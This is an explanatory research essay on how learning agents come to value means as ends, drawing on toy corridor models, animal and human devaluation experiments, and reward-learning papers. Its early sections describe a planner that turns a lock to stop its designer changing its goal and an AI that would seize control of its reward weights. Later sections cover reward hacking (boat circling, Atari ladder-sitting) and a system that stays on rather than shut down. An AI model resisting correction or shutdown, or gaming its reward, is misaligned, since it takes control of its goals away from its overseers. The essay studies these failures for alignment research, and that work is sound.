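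Suppose there is a lock beside s0. Turning it takes one step and prevents the designer from closing G. A planner that cares only about G estimates a probability p that the designer will close G before the planner arrives. Walking straight to G is worth (1 − p) × 0.6561. Turning the lock first delays arrival by one step, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.6561, or about 0.59. The planner turns the lock whenever p is above 0.1.

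The table agent can't make a comparable calculation, because its values are based on what followed each state in the past, and none represents the chance that the designer will step in. Stale values are therefore enough to make a preference persist, but to resist a change, an agent must also foresee it.

The planner's choice also depends on the standard it uses to judge the future. Suppose G is certain to close unless the planner turns the lock. A planner that cares about its own reward, whatever the reward is for, would turn the lock, because locking is worth 0.59 and waiting in s0 is worth 0.5. If waiting gave a reward of 0.07 a step, it would be worth 0.7, and this planner would let the change go ahead. A planner that cares only about G would turn the lock in both cases.

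One formal analysis of self-modifying agents concludes that self-modification is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences of a modification and judges them by its current goals. Such an agent has reason to avoid careless changes to its goals, but also to resist when its designers try to change them.

The two harms can look alike in practice. An agent that learned to open doors on its way to G may open one that the designer shut to keep it out, without knowing why the door is shut. An agent that goes through many changes of goal during training might also find by trial and error that turning the lock increases its reward, and its table would then have an entry for the lock. An agent with foresight doesn't need this trial and error and can resist the first change it meets.

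Hudson argues that agents normally have a motive to resist, since most goals are better achieved by an agent that continues to pursue them. Menon and colleagues want agents that hold to their goals under pressure, but warn that such agents may also be harder to correct.

### Changing what an AI wants

Participants in an online exchange about brain-like AI discussed whether an agent's learned valuations would anticipate a change of reward. The exchange began with a proposal to keep old preferences from persisting after such a change. In a typical model-free agent, a new reward function changes behaviour only gradually. The proposal would give the AI a separate value function for each of several drives, such as curiosity and doing what people ask, and combine them using weights that people can adjust. Changing a weight would then change the AI's long-term plans immediately. In the corridor,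 an agent with one table for G and another for waiting would stay in s0 as soon as the designer set the weight on G to zero. The proposal presents this kind of control as a critical safety requirement for advanced AI, like the requirement that a car's wheels respond immediately to the steering wheel.

A commenter asked whether such an AI would leave the controls alone. Its valuations come from experience, and it has never experienced a change to its reward function. It might therefore know that such a change would defeat its goals but not be motivated by that knowledge, much as people who have only read about cocaine don't crave it.

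But the commenter then gave a counterexample. An AI playing a video game can learn to avoid an enemy without first losing to it, as long as the AI values winning and can predict that the enemy will stop it. Similarly, an AI that values some outcome will try to block a new reward function if it predicts that the function would prevent that outcome. It would accept only changes that helped it achieve what it already wanted. The proposal's originator agreed that an AI with preferences about outcomes would, other things being equal, want to seize the controls, and admitted to having no good plan for using them to make AI safe.

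The counterexample is convincing for an agent that judges plans by their predicted results, but it doesn't apply to the table agent in the corridor, which predicts nothing about the designer. Many real systems fall between the two, and the exchange included no experiment to show how much foresight an agent needs for the counterexample to apply.

*Proper value learning through indifference* proposes making an AI indifferent to changes in its values, so that it has no motive to resist them, by compensating it for whatever it would lose. Any desire for better values is left to a separate module that people might be able to adjust. In the corridor, a planner in s0 that cares only about G would lose 0.6561 if G closed. If the designer credits it with that amount when G closes, it gains nothing by turning the lock. Some proposals for agents that accept shutdown pursue a similar indifference. But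 compensation doesn't update a table of values, so an agent that didn't object to G closing would still have 0.729 stored for s1 and would still make its six trips.

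## Evidence from animals and people

John Stuart Mill argued in chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people can come to want a means for its own sake, and he used money as an example. He wrote that money has no more original appeal than a heap of shiny pebbles, and that its worth lies in what it buys. But many people want to have money more than they want to spend it, and the wish to have it can grow while their other desires fade. Mill concluded that they desire money "not for the sake of an end, but as part of the end". He thought people could come to love virtue in the same way.

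A miser who no longer cares for fine dinners may still have good reasons to hoard, though, because savings protect against illness and old age and bring a certain standing. The psychologist B. F. Skinner later suggested that money is an especially strong reward because people have experienced it together with many basic rewards, such as food and drink. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026), a review of how people and animals acquire their goals, finds at best modest experimental support for this idea.

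Gordon Allport turned Mill's observation into a general theory in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). He held that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then persist without them. One of his examples is a man who first went to sea to earn a living, has since become a rich banker, and still longs for the sea. He no longer needs the wage, so it can't explain the longing. But the sea may also have given him company and adventure from the start, and he may long for it because he still wants those.

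Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for shows and advertisements. Their paper *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961) describes a raccoon they tried to train to drop coins into a metal box in return for food. It easily learned to pick up a coin but had trouble letting go. When the Brelands began to require two coins, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. This behavior got worse over time even though it brought no food.

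The Brelands attributed the raccoon's behavior to instinct, although giving up food to hold on to coins looks like a strong case of leaked value. Raccoons rub and wash their food, and this one had come to associate the coins so closely with food that it handled them the same way. On this account, the rubbing was part of how the raccoon pursued food, which it still wanted. The rubbing also increased with practice, whereas stale value shrinks as unrewarded trips accumulate.

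### Making the food unattractive

Experimenters can remove a rat's goal more cleanly than anyone can remove a miser's. In *outcome devaluation*, a hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food. While the lever is out of reach, the experimenter makes that food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers food, so the rat can't learn during the test that pressing produces something it no longer likes. It has to act on what it already knows, like the corridor agent on its first decision after G closes.

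The result depends on how long the rat has trained. In Christopher Adams's *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982), rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less when the food was spoiled. After 500 rewarded presses, spoiling the food made little difference. Rigoli describes a general pattern in which behaviour resists devaluation after long training but not after short training.

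The table agent in the corridor would not show this pattern. Once its table is accurate, further trips change nothing, so it wastes six trips after G closes whether it made 100 or 500 trips beforehand. Training length would matter if the step size shrank with practice, because old values would then take longer to correct. It would also matter if the animal began by planning and gradually came to rely on stored responses. Psychologists usually favour the second explanation. *Neuroimaging studies of the striatum in cognition Part I* summarises a version by Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson, in which the animal first learns what its action produces, then how much that outcome is worth, and after many repetitions responds to the situation regardless of the outcome.

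The effect of long training is harder to find in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit et al., 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits through long training. Automatic behaviour also need not be rigid. *Can the Brain Strategically Go on Automatic Pilot?* describes a brain-imaging experiment in which some participants used if-then plans to learn their responses. These participants were faster and more accurate than the others early in training, and no less flexible when the goals changed.

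### Wants that change at once and wants that don't

Devaluation works only if the animal knows that the food has become less attractive, and it may have to learn this by eating. In a 1992 experiment that Rigoli describes, Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then fed one group until they were full. When the lever delivered nothing, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When it delivered food again, the full rats stopped pressing after a few trials. They had previously eaten that food only when hungry, so they had not learned how little it was worth to them when full.

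Dickinson and Balleine found the same thing with thirst. Hungry rats could press a lever for sugar water or pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later tested thirsty, with both devices disconnected, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats had drunk the sugar water while thirsty before they saw the lever, and they pressed much more than they pulled in the same test. Psychologists call this *incentive learning*, in which an animal learns by experience what an outcome is worth in a particular bodily state.

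The Dead Sea salt experiment, by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge of the University of Michigan, seems to contradict this. In a test cage, a small stick came out of the wall for eight seconds while a sound played, and then a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats came to dread the stick, and one stayed pressed against the opposite wall. The researchers then injected the rats with two chemicals that produce the sensation of severe salt deprivation. The next time the stick appeared, with no spray, the rats ran to it, jumped on it and gnawed it. They had never lacked salt before, so they could not have learned from experience that it would now be good.

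The essay *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* proposes a way to reconcile the two results. In its account, the brain makes one general forecast of how good things are about to be, learned from the past, and many narrow forecasts of bodily events, such as a mouthful of salt. Innate circuits evaluate the narrow forecasts according to the body's current needs, so a change in the body can immediately reverse what the animal wants. But the narrow forecasts fade when an outcome is more than a few seconds or a few steps away. This could explain the different results, because the salt arrived the instant the stick withdrew, while the lever-pressing rats had to press, walk to a food tray and open its flap.

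Balleine's 1992 experiment incidentally tests this, because the rats had also learned to open the flap for food. Rats that had trained hungry and were now full still pressed the lever often but rarely opened the flap, though this may just be because they could smell the food behind it. A 1995 follow-up looked more carefully at an action's distance from the outcome and found that incentive learning mattered slightly for actions just before the outcome and more for earlier ones. The essay presents its account as a hypothesis and does little to rule out others.

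The corridor shows a similar pattern for a simpler reason, because the correction starts beside G and reaches s1 last. The pattern in rats is odder, because a rat that turned back at the flap would return to the lever and press it again.

### When a cue becomes a reward

A rat may press a lever out of habit without wanting the lever. If it wanted the lever, it would do something new to get to it. Experiments on *conditioned reinforcement* test for wanting by seeing whether an animal will learn a new action just to produce a signal that used to come before food.

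In the standard design, a rat sees a visual cue before each delivery of food. Later it gets a new lever that turns on the cue without delivering food. Rats press the lever repeatedly, but they may want the cue itself or may expect food to follow. To test this, Parkinson and colleagues (2005) taught rats that the cue predicted sugar water, then devalued the sugar water by pairing it with lithium chloride. The rats still worked for the cue. Rigoli takes this as proof that the cue had become valuable in itself, and cites a 2008 study by Burke and colleagues in support.

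The further back a signal is in the chain leading to food, the less its value may depend on the food. In an experiment by Rescorla (1980), animals learned that a visual cue predicted food and then, with no food present, that a tone predicted the visual cue. After the food was devalued, they stopped responding to the visual cue but still responded to the tone. Rigoli infers that the animals valued the visual cue partly as a route to food and the tone entirely for itself. However, the experiment measured conditioned responses such as salivation, and nobody has tested whether animals will work for the tone after devaluation.

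Rigoli concludes from these results that neutral outcomes can become rewards in themselves. He proposes that the brain first stores a value for the cue, through the same kind of model-free learning that fills the corridor's table, and that this value then enters the reward function the animal uses to plan. He considers the objection that, by definition, a stored value can't belong to a reward function, and rejects it as too strict.

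But stale value alone could produce Parkinson's result, so the distinction between reward and value matters here. Suppose a table agent has a value of 0.9 stored for the cue when the experimenter spoils the food. The agent uses the corridor's discount factor of 0.9 and step size of 0.5, and it then finds a lever that turns on the cue. Its first press raises the value of pressing from 0 to 0.405, even though no reward followed and the reward function has not changed. The cue's value then halves each time it appears without a reward. The value of pressing stays at 0.405 after the second press, then drops to about 0.30 after the third and about 0.20 after the fourth.

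If a cue had become a reward in its own right, the rat would keep pressing indefinitely. Rigoli reports that conditioned reinforcers lose their power when they appear repeatedly without any innate reward, which fits stale value better. This doesn't settle the matter, because in ordinary conditioning a response that has died out can return in a different cage or after some time. It is still an open question whether this also happens with cues that animals work for, and whether longer training makes such cues more resistant to devaluation.

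Some evidence suggests that the brain handles the two kinds of value separately. Burke and colleagues damaged rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Rigoli interprets their results as showing that this region handles the link between a cue and the food it predicts, but not the value of the cue itself. If so, an animal's expectation of what a cue leads to can be up to date while its liking for the cue is out of date.

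People also come to value things that were never a means to anything else. In a study by Greer and Singer-Dudek (2008), children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct answer, which did not improve their performance. After they watched other children receive discs, the discs did improve their performance, although they had never exchanged one for anything. Rigoli suggests that the children came to want the discs because they believed their peers wanted them. This is another rival explanation for apparent leaks in people, since the banker may love the sea because other sailors did.

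### Taking up a goal for one trial

People can also form new goals very quickly. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, had people learn by trial and error with abstract images in place of the usual points. Participants saw each new goal image once before it served as the sign of success. They learned from these images, and brain scans showed reward-like signals in the dopamine circuits that respond to ordinary rewards. Activity in the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and self-control, seemed to help shape those signals.

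So a person can value something because they were told to, without first learning that it leads to food or money. The brain's response to ordinary options also depends on the current goal. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav, 2019), people picked either the best or the worst of several options. Their choices and brain activity depended more on how well an option suited the task than on how rewarding it was, although the researchers also detected separate signals of expected reward.

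One-time goals are harder to learn from than points. Molinaro and Collins, in *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, had 90 people learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. They averaged 79% correct when success earned a point and 65% when it produced a goal image that changed on every trial. Another 93 people had the same goal image throughout and did almost as well with it (76%) as with points (79%). They also came to like it, rating it 0.65 above the non-goal image on a five-point scale after the experiment, compared with a negligible 0.05 before.

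That liking might be the start of an adopted means, but nobody asked the participants to give anything up for the image after the task. Most of their answers were correct, so they had also seen that image more often than the other one, and familiarity may explain some of the preference.

In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) draw on six experiments to argue that people first hold a new goal in working memory, which leaves less room for learning, and with repetition replace it with a simple stored rule, such as "purple images are good". Among 54 people, learning got worse as the number of goal images in a block rose from one to four. Another 51 learned better when a single feature separated goals from non-goals than when they had to combine three. Learning also suffered when the same image was a goal on some trials and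 a non-goal on others, which suggests that people partly retain old labels. The experiments didn't test whether people would keep pursuing a stored goal after it stopped applying, but a stored rule seems more likely to outlast its purpose than a goal held in mind for one trial.

People have some trouble dropping a goal even when they are shown the new one. In *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning*, 192 people chose between two actions that could each produce a gold circle, a black circle, both or neither. On some trials the gold circle earned a point and the black one had no effect, while on the others the black circle took one away and the gold one had no effect. The screen showed the current values while people decided, and the goal changed on about 42% of trials.

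Participants often avoided the black circle when it was harmless, but showed only weak signs of chasing the gold circle when it was worthless. Forgetfulness is a poor explanation because it should have caused both errors. The researchers suggest that always avoiding the black circle saves the effort of switching. In their simulations, this habit was as effective as full planning at avoiding punishment, but missed some reward. Avoiding the black circle was an end in this task, not a means, so the result is relevant to whether people drop temporary preferences but provides little evidence about whether they come to value means as ends.

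Past reward can also leave a lasting effect that does no harm. In *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024) showed 86 people a field of moving shapes and had them judge its colour, shape or direction, depending on a signal. Correct answers under one rule earned 50 cents 85% of the time, against 15% for the other two. After a six-minute break, participants completed a test phase that they knew would bring no rewards. They were still more accurate and about 1.7% faster under the rule that had paid more often, but the researchers found no sign that they were worse at switching away from it. They gave up nothing for the old rule, so by the sacrifice test this isn't leaked value.

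### What carries over to artificial learners

The devaluation test can be used on artificial agents almost unchanged. Wan and colleagues also changed the outcome in one place and tested planners elsewhere, before they could relearn, to identify those that had not revised their saved values. Judging by the experiments on hunger and thirst, an agent may need to experience an outcome both before and after it loses its value. For example, a delivery robot that has only visited a depot when parcels were waiting may not have learned what an empty depot is worth.

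The animal results are weaker evidence about how often artificial agents will leak value. Hunger returns every day, so a rat loses little by still valuing a route to food after a meal, but an assistant's cancelled task may never return. Rats also have innate circuits that make salt attractive when the body needs it, which an artificial agent lacks unless its designers build them in. There is also little reason to expect a language model to share the particular limits of human working memory that make it hard for people to take on new goals.

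Artificial learners are easier to study than animals in one important respect, because an engineer can read their reward function and, if they have a table or a critic, their stored values as well. Nobody can read a rat's reward function, which is why it is so hard to tell whether the rats in Parkinson's experiment had acquired a new reward or an out-of-date value. Where an artificial agent's reward function rewards the means, the engineer can find the fault without testing the agent.

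## Reward functions that pay for the means

Finding a conflated reward in the code does not show how much harm it will do. Suppose the designer of the corridor, hoping to speed up learning, adds a reward of 0.1 each time the agent enters s3. The agent still walks to G, but if the added reward is 0.2, it never gets there. At s4, it can step into G for a reward of 1 and end the episode, or turn back and re-enter s3 every second step, which is worth 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.2 + 0.81² × 0.2 + … ≈ 1.05. The agent starts to prefer turning back when the added reward exceeds about 0.19, less than a fifth of the reward for reaching G.

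In the first edition of their textbook in 1998, Sutton and Barto warned against rewarding subgoals, since the agent may find a way to collect those rewards without achieving the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that such rewards can do serious damage even when they are small. This challenges the more hopeful view that they do little damage because an agent rewarded for reaching states that people value will tend to do the task as a person would.

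### Stopping one step short

In their example, an agent runs forever in an environment with three states. The *common state* gives a reward of 0 per step. The *instrumental goal*, a route state, gives −1. The *terminal goal*, the target state, gives a large reward M. At each step, the agent chooses to move or stay. Moving from the common state takes it to the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. Moving from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent always returns to the common state.

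If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the agent spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, so a full cycle averages 102 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99. Suppose the agent trains on a proxy reward that is correct everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it gives 5 instead of −1.

| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Go round the full cycle | 99/102 ≈ 0.97 | 105/102 ≈ 1.03 |
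| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 5 |

Whatever the rewards on these states, one of these three policies is optimal. The proxy still gives 20 times as much reward for the terminal goal, but each visit there commits the agent to another hundred steps or so in the common state. The agent trained on the proxy therefore goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, one step from the terminal goal. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst average any policy can get.

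To say how large the error in a proxy is, Marklund and colleagues define a *degree of conflation*, β (beta). A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if

c · r̂ + k = (1 − β) · r + β · V*

at every state, for some positive number c and some number k. Here r is the true reward and V* is the value of each state under the best policy. Multiplying all rewards by c or adding k to them does not change which policy is best, so the definition ignores both. β is above 0 and at most 1. At β = 1, the proxy simply is the value function.

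In an endless task, total reward can grow without limit, so V* measures how much more reward than its long-run average the agent can expect from a state onward. If we set the common state's value to zero, the instrumental goal has a value of about 97.06 and the terminal goal about 99.03. The true rewards of those two states differ by 101, but their values differ by only about 2, because an agent at the instrumental goal is one step from the terminal goal. Mixing even a little value into the reward therefore makes the instrumental goal look much better than it is.

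The proxy that gives the instrumental goal a reward of 5 has a β of about 0.06. The agent would stop short even at a β just above 0.02, which corresponds to a reward of about 1. This tipping point depends heavily on how long the agent has to wait in the common state. With M still at 100, an ε of 0.1 raises it to about 0.12, and an ε of 0.5 raises it to about 0.58. When ε is small, the tipping point is roughly ε + 1/M.

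Theorem 1 of the paper states that in this environment, for any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, every policy that is optimal for the proxy earns a true reward of −1 per step if M is large enough and ε is small enough. In the longer version, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove that an ε below β/3 and an M above 9/β² are enough. For a β of 0.06, that means an ε below 0.02 and an M above 2,500. These bounds are conservative, since the agent in the table fails with an M of only 100.

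Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment this sensitive. It has high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often, and high-value states with well below average reward that the agent can visit often. The corridor is similar, because entering G ends the episode while the agent can re-enter s3 any number of times.

Many temporary preferences are, by design, for goals that can be reached only once. A robot can deliver a given parcel only once, but it can drive up to the customer's door any number of times. If its reward function rewards each approach, the robot has a reason not to deliver the parcel. With a standing task, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees, the agent can stay in the target state, so it has less to gain from stopping short of it.

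### How people's choices put value into the reward

Even a careful designer can conflate means with ends, because developers often learn a reward function from people's choices, which depend on both. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often. But if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for a healthier kind of ice cream.

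Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, popularised the standard way of learning from such choices. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network, the *reward model*, learns to assign rewards that explain the choices, and the agent trains on those rewards. The method assumes that

P(person picks clip 1) = σ(R₁ − R₂)

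where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the rewards within each clip. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns the difference into a probability. If the sums are equal, the person picks each clip half the time. If clip 1 is ahead by 2, the person picks it about 88% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

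According to this formula, what happens after a clip ends makes no difference. But the clips lasted only one or two seconds, and a person who sees a chess player capture the queen will probably prefer that clip because it makes a win more likely. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a model that includes this expectation:

P(person picks clip 1) = σ([R₁ + V(end of clip 1)] − [R₂ + V(end of clip 2)])

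V is the future reward the person expects from the clip's final state. They call the sum in each bracket the *bootstrapped return* because, like temporal-difference learning, it uses an estimate in place of rewards that haven't arrived yet.

Suppose people choose in this second way, but the developers fit the first formula. Theorem 2 of Marklund and colleagues covers the case where each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state. The reward for the starting state is the same in both clips and cancels out, so the person's choice depends only on the values of the two end states. The first formula has no term for value, so it attributes the whole difference to reward. If the comparisons link all the states, directly or through other states, and the developers have unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which corresponds to a β of 1.

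In the three-state example, a person who sees the agent either remain in the common state or reach the instrumental goal will almost always prefer that it reach the goal, because the value gap is 97. A person who sees it either stay at the instrumental goal or move on to the terminal goal will prefer that it move on about 88% of the time, because the gap is only about 2. The standard method turns these choices into rewards of 0, 97.06 and 99.03. Staying at the instrumental goal then earns 97.06 per step, while the full cycle earns an average of (97.06 + 99.03)/102, or about 1.92. The agent therefore stays at the instrumental goal, even though the people who trained it usually preferred to see it move on.

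Theorem 3 shows that this failure doesn't need an enormous prize or a long wait. If people know the true values, the agent gets stuck for any ε between 0 and 1, provided that

M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

For an ε of 0.01, this means an M above about 1.01, and for an ε of 0.5, above about 2.33.

No finite set of choices could measure a gap of 97, since people would choose the same way every time. This matters little here. If the method learned rewards of 0, 10 and 12, the agent would still earn 10 per step by staying and about 0.22 by going round. The restriction to single steps from a shared start matters more, because the clips that Christiano and colleagues used were longer and generally began in different states. Marklund and colleagues expect but do not prove that, with longer clips, the learned reward would be some mixture of reward and value and the agent would still get stuck.

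The claim that people choose by what they expect has some support. Marklund and Van Roy cite results from Christiano and colleagues in which the learned reward functions gave reward where people anticipated it. Mark Ho and colleagues found in 2015 that people giving rewards and punishments often judged an action against the best one available rather than by its immediate result. An agent that treated such feedback as ordinary reward could learn to remain in states that gave no true reward.

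### Learning the expectation separately

To fix this, Marklund and Van Roy propose fitting the second formula to people's choices and learning reward and value as two separate functions. The agent then trains on the reward function and not on the value function, which holds the person's expectations.

They illustrate the benefit with a robot that should reach a treasure quickly, with a penalty of 1 per step. In one clip, the robot ends at the left edge of a grid after one step. In the other, it ends nearer the treasure after two. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end prefers the longer clip. Someone who believes the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure, prefers the shorter one. Both want the robot to reach the treasure quickly and disagree only about how the grid works. The separate value function can account for that disagreement, so the method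 can recover the same reward from either person's preferences.

Marklund and Van Roy prove this from two axioms. The first is that some reward function captures the person's preferences over everything that might happen in an endless future. The second is that the person imagines how events would continue after each clip and prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the imagined future that includes it. The person may be wrong about the rules that govern how events continue, but they must imagine the same rules for every clip, and where the agent starts must not affect how often it visits each state in the long run.

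Given these axioms, some pair of reward and value functions explains all the person's choices between clips, and in any such pair the reward function correctly ranks the endless futures. A false belief about the environment can change the learned reward only by adding the same constant to every state, which does not affect the best policy.

They tested the method on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people. Both wanted the robot to go to the top right corner and stay there, but one believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. This person valued all the corners highly, because each seemed close to the goal. Each simulated person chose between three-step clips at random, with the probabilities given by the second formula. The method recovered the shared reward function from either person's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical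 error to 0.1, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1.

At 750 comparisons an hour, a rate used in later work on Atari games, a person would need 20 hours to do the labelling for only 25 squares. Learning was slower still when the researchers multiplied the person's values by 2, 4 or 8, because the expectations then obscured more of the reward. It was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the two values cancel.

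For the remedy to work, the clips must also differ in the rewards received before the end. In the single-step comparisons of Theorem 2, the reward cancels and only the values remain, so those choices contain no information about the reward.

The method still works if people ignore the future, because it can set every value to zero. But it can fail if people score each action by its advantage while holding false beliefs about the environment. It also assumes that people see everything relevant in a clip and that their reward depends on the same description of the state that the learner uses. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) treats that last assumption as an open difficulty, because people may keep track of a situation differently from the agent.

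Marklund and colleagues concede that perfectly separating instrumental goals from terminal ones may be too difficult, and in an environment like theirs even a small remaining error can make the agent fail. If we rescale the three-state rewards to run from 0 to 1, raising the reward for the instrumental goal by just 0.02 traps the agent. The simulated grid had a typical error five times that size after 15,000 comparisons, though it may tolerate larger errors because the robot can stay at its goal once it arrives.

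### What trained agents did

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to steer a bicycle to a goal. As Marklund and colleagues recount, the agent got a reward for moving closer to the goal instead of for reaching it, so it learned to circle the goal at varying distances, collecting reward indefinitely without arriving. Circling works only if the agent gains more reward by approaching than it loses by moving away. Potential-based shaping calculates progress rewards in a way that removes this net gain.

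Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI described a similar failure in 2016. Their agent raced a boat. Its designers wanted it to complete laps as quickly as possible, but the reward came from hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing the lap. People had written both reward functions by hand.

The best-known cases with a learned reward come from Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine games, using up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds. Normally, the reward model kept learning from new comparisons while the agent trained. In one experiment, they instead froze a reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new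 agent learned to collect ever more predicted reward while its game score collapsed.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The agent trained on the frozen reward model climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, it moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch him. It sometimes jumped but missed. Marklund and colleagues interpret staying on the ladder and pacing below the window as conflation of reward and value. They treat the missed jumps as a separate fault, in which the reward model apparently rewarded almost catching the suspect.

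These agents behaved much like the one in the three-state example, but human expectations probably weren't the cause. In most of their experiments, Ibarz and colleagues replaced the human raters with a program that always chose the clip with more game points, regardless of what was likely to happen next. The labels used to train the frozen models probably came from this program, because they took each model from the best of several runs and had only one run per game with human raters.

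Ibarz and colleagues offer a different explanation, that their reward models were imprecise about timing. A comparison gives one judgement for a whole clip and doesn't show which moment earned the points. A model trained this way could reward the moments just before a success, even if the rater cared only about the success. If that is what happened on the ladder, fitting a separate value function for the rater would not directly address the cause.

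Van Roy's notes attribute the ladder case to human choices in the work of Christiano and colleagues. But Ibarz and colleagues list Montezuma's Revenge among the three games they added to the earlier study's set, and Marklund and colleagues credit Ibarz.

The runs with human raters are better evidence about expectations. In Pong and Breakout, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. Raters also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. Ibarz and colleagues report that this produced "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. The raters were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, so telling people to ignore the future may not be enough. Labelling errors also contributed to the poor results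 in Montezuma's Revenge.

Sometimes the raters' expectations seem to have helped. In Beamrider, agents trained on human choices did better than agents trained on the program's choices, and Ibarz and colleagues think this was probably because the raters rewarded useful steps along the way. Christiano and colleagues likewise suggest that human feedback can work better than the true reward for this reason. The hopeful view is right about some tasks, but neither study tested whether the two properties Marklund and colleagues identified predict which tasks those are.

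Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it was frozen. People who keep comparing clips during training can mark down a new trick as soon as it becomes common. But people also kept labeling clips in the human runs of Pong and Breakout, and their labels taught the agent to value hits over points. Continued feedback can correct a reward model that misrepresents what raters prefer, but not a preference for the means among the raters themselves.

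### Two hypothetical cases

Marklund and colleagues also describe two hypothetical systems. One is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute, and then for longer periods. A reward function learned from choices between transcripts of such sessions would probably reward each short success. Since a cured patient leaves and provides no more reward, the AI might keep asking for one-minute successes instead of moving on to longer ones.

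The provider would presumably notice and fix that behaviour, but the AI might then settle on another intermediate step that needed its own fix. Marklund and colleagues therefore want a remedy that doesn't depend on spotting each bad behaviour. The therapist example has both properties that cause trouble, because a patient is cured only once but can resist an urge for a minute many times.

In the other case, people want an AI system to shut down. Steps towards shutdown are useful to them, so a conflated reward function rewards each step. The system then has a reason to stay on and repeat those steps. This differs from the usual argument about shutdown, in which an agent stays on to pursue some other goal, because here the system's only source of reward is progress towards being switched off. The example depends on the steps being repeatable. If saving its files earned a reward only the first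 time, the system would soon have no more reward to gain by staying on.

### How far the result reaches

Theorem 1 covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real reward functions. The same c, k and β must satisfy the equation at every state. Three states give three equations in three unknowns, so a proxy can often fit. A reward model for an Atari game would have to satisfy the equation at a vast number of screens, and almost any small irregularity would prevent that. Conflation in a looser sense may have affected the agents in the games, but the theorem does not apply to them.

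The theorem also assumes an agent that values distant rewards as much as near ones. Suppose the agent in the three-state example has a discount factor of 0.9 and trains on the same proxy, which gives a reward of 5 at the instrumental goal. Staying there forever is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, while moving on every time it returns is worth about 102, so the agent moves on. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Ibarz and colleagues used for their Atari agents, staying is worth 500 and moving on about 203, so the agent stays. Staying becomes the better choice at a discount factor of about 0.96, so whether the same reward error does serious harm can depend on the agent's discount factor.

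A fixed end to the run also limits the damage. If an agent already at the instrumental goal knows that 50 steps of reward remain, its best plan under the proxy is to collect 5 per step for 49 steps and enter the terminal goal on the last step. Its true reward is then 100 − 49 = 51. That is less than the 99 it would get by going straight to the terminal goal, even without a second cycle, but the people who set the task still get what they wanted, only later. The true reward averages −1 per step only if the agent can put off the terminal goal forever.

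No published experiment seems to have varied the degree of conflation in a trained agent and measured the harm yet. Marklund and colleagues call for work on how the failure shows up in real environments, and Van Roy restates the theorem in notes from December 2025 but adds no new test. The remedy has also not been tested with real people, since the grid experiment used simulated people who chose by exactly the formula the method assumes.

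## Agents that learn to pursue the means under a correct reward

Even with a correct reward function, an agent can learn to pursue a means for its own sake. If two goals lead to the same actions in every training situation, as "enter G" and "pass through s4 and then enter G" did in the corridor, training can't select for one over the other.

### Keys and chests

The first clear example comes from a maze game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent picks up keys by walking over them, and the keys it holds appear in the top right corner of the screen. If the agent reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens, one key disappears and the agent gets a reward. Picking up a key gives no reward.

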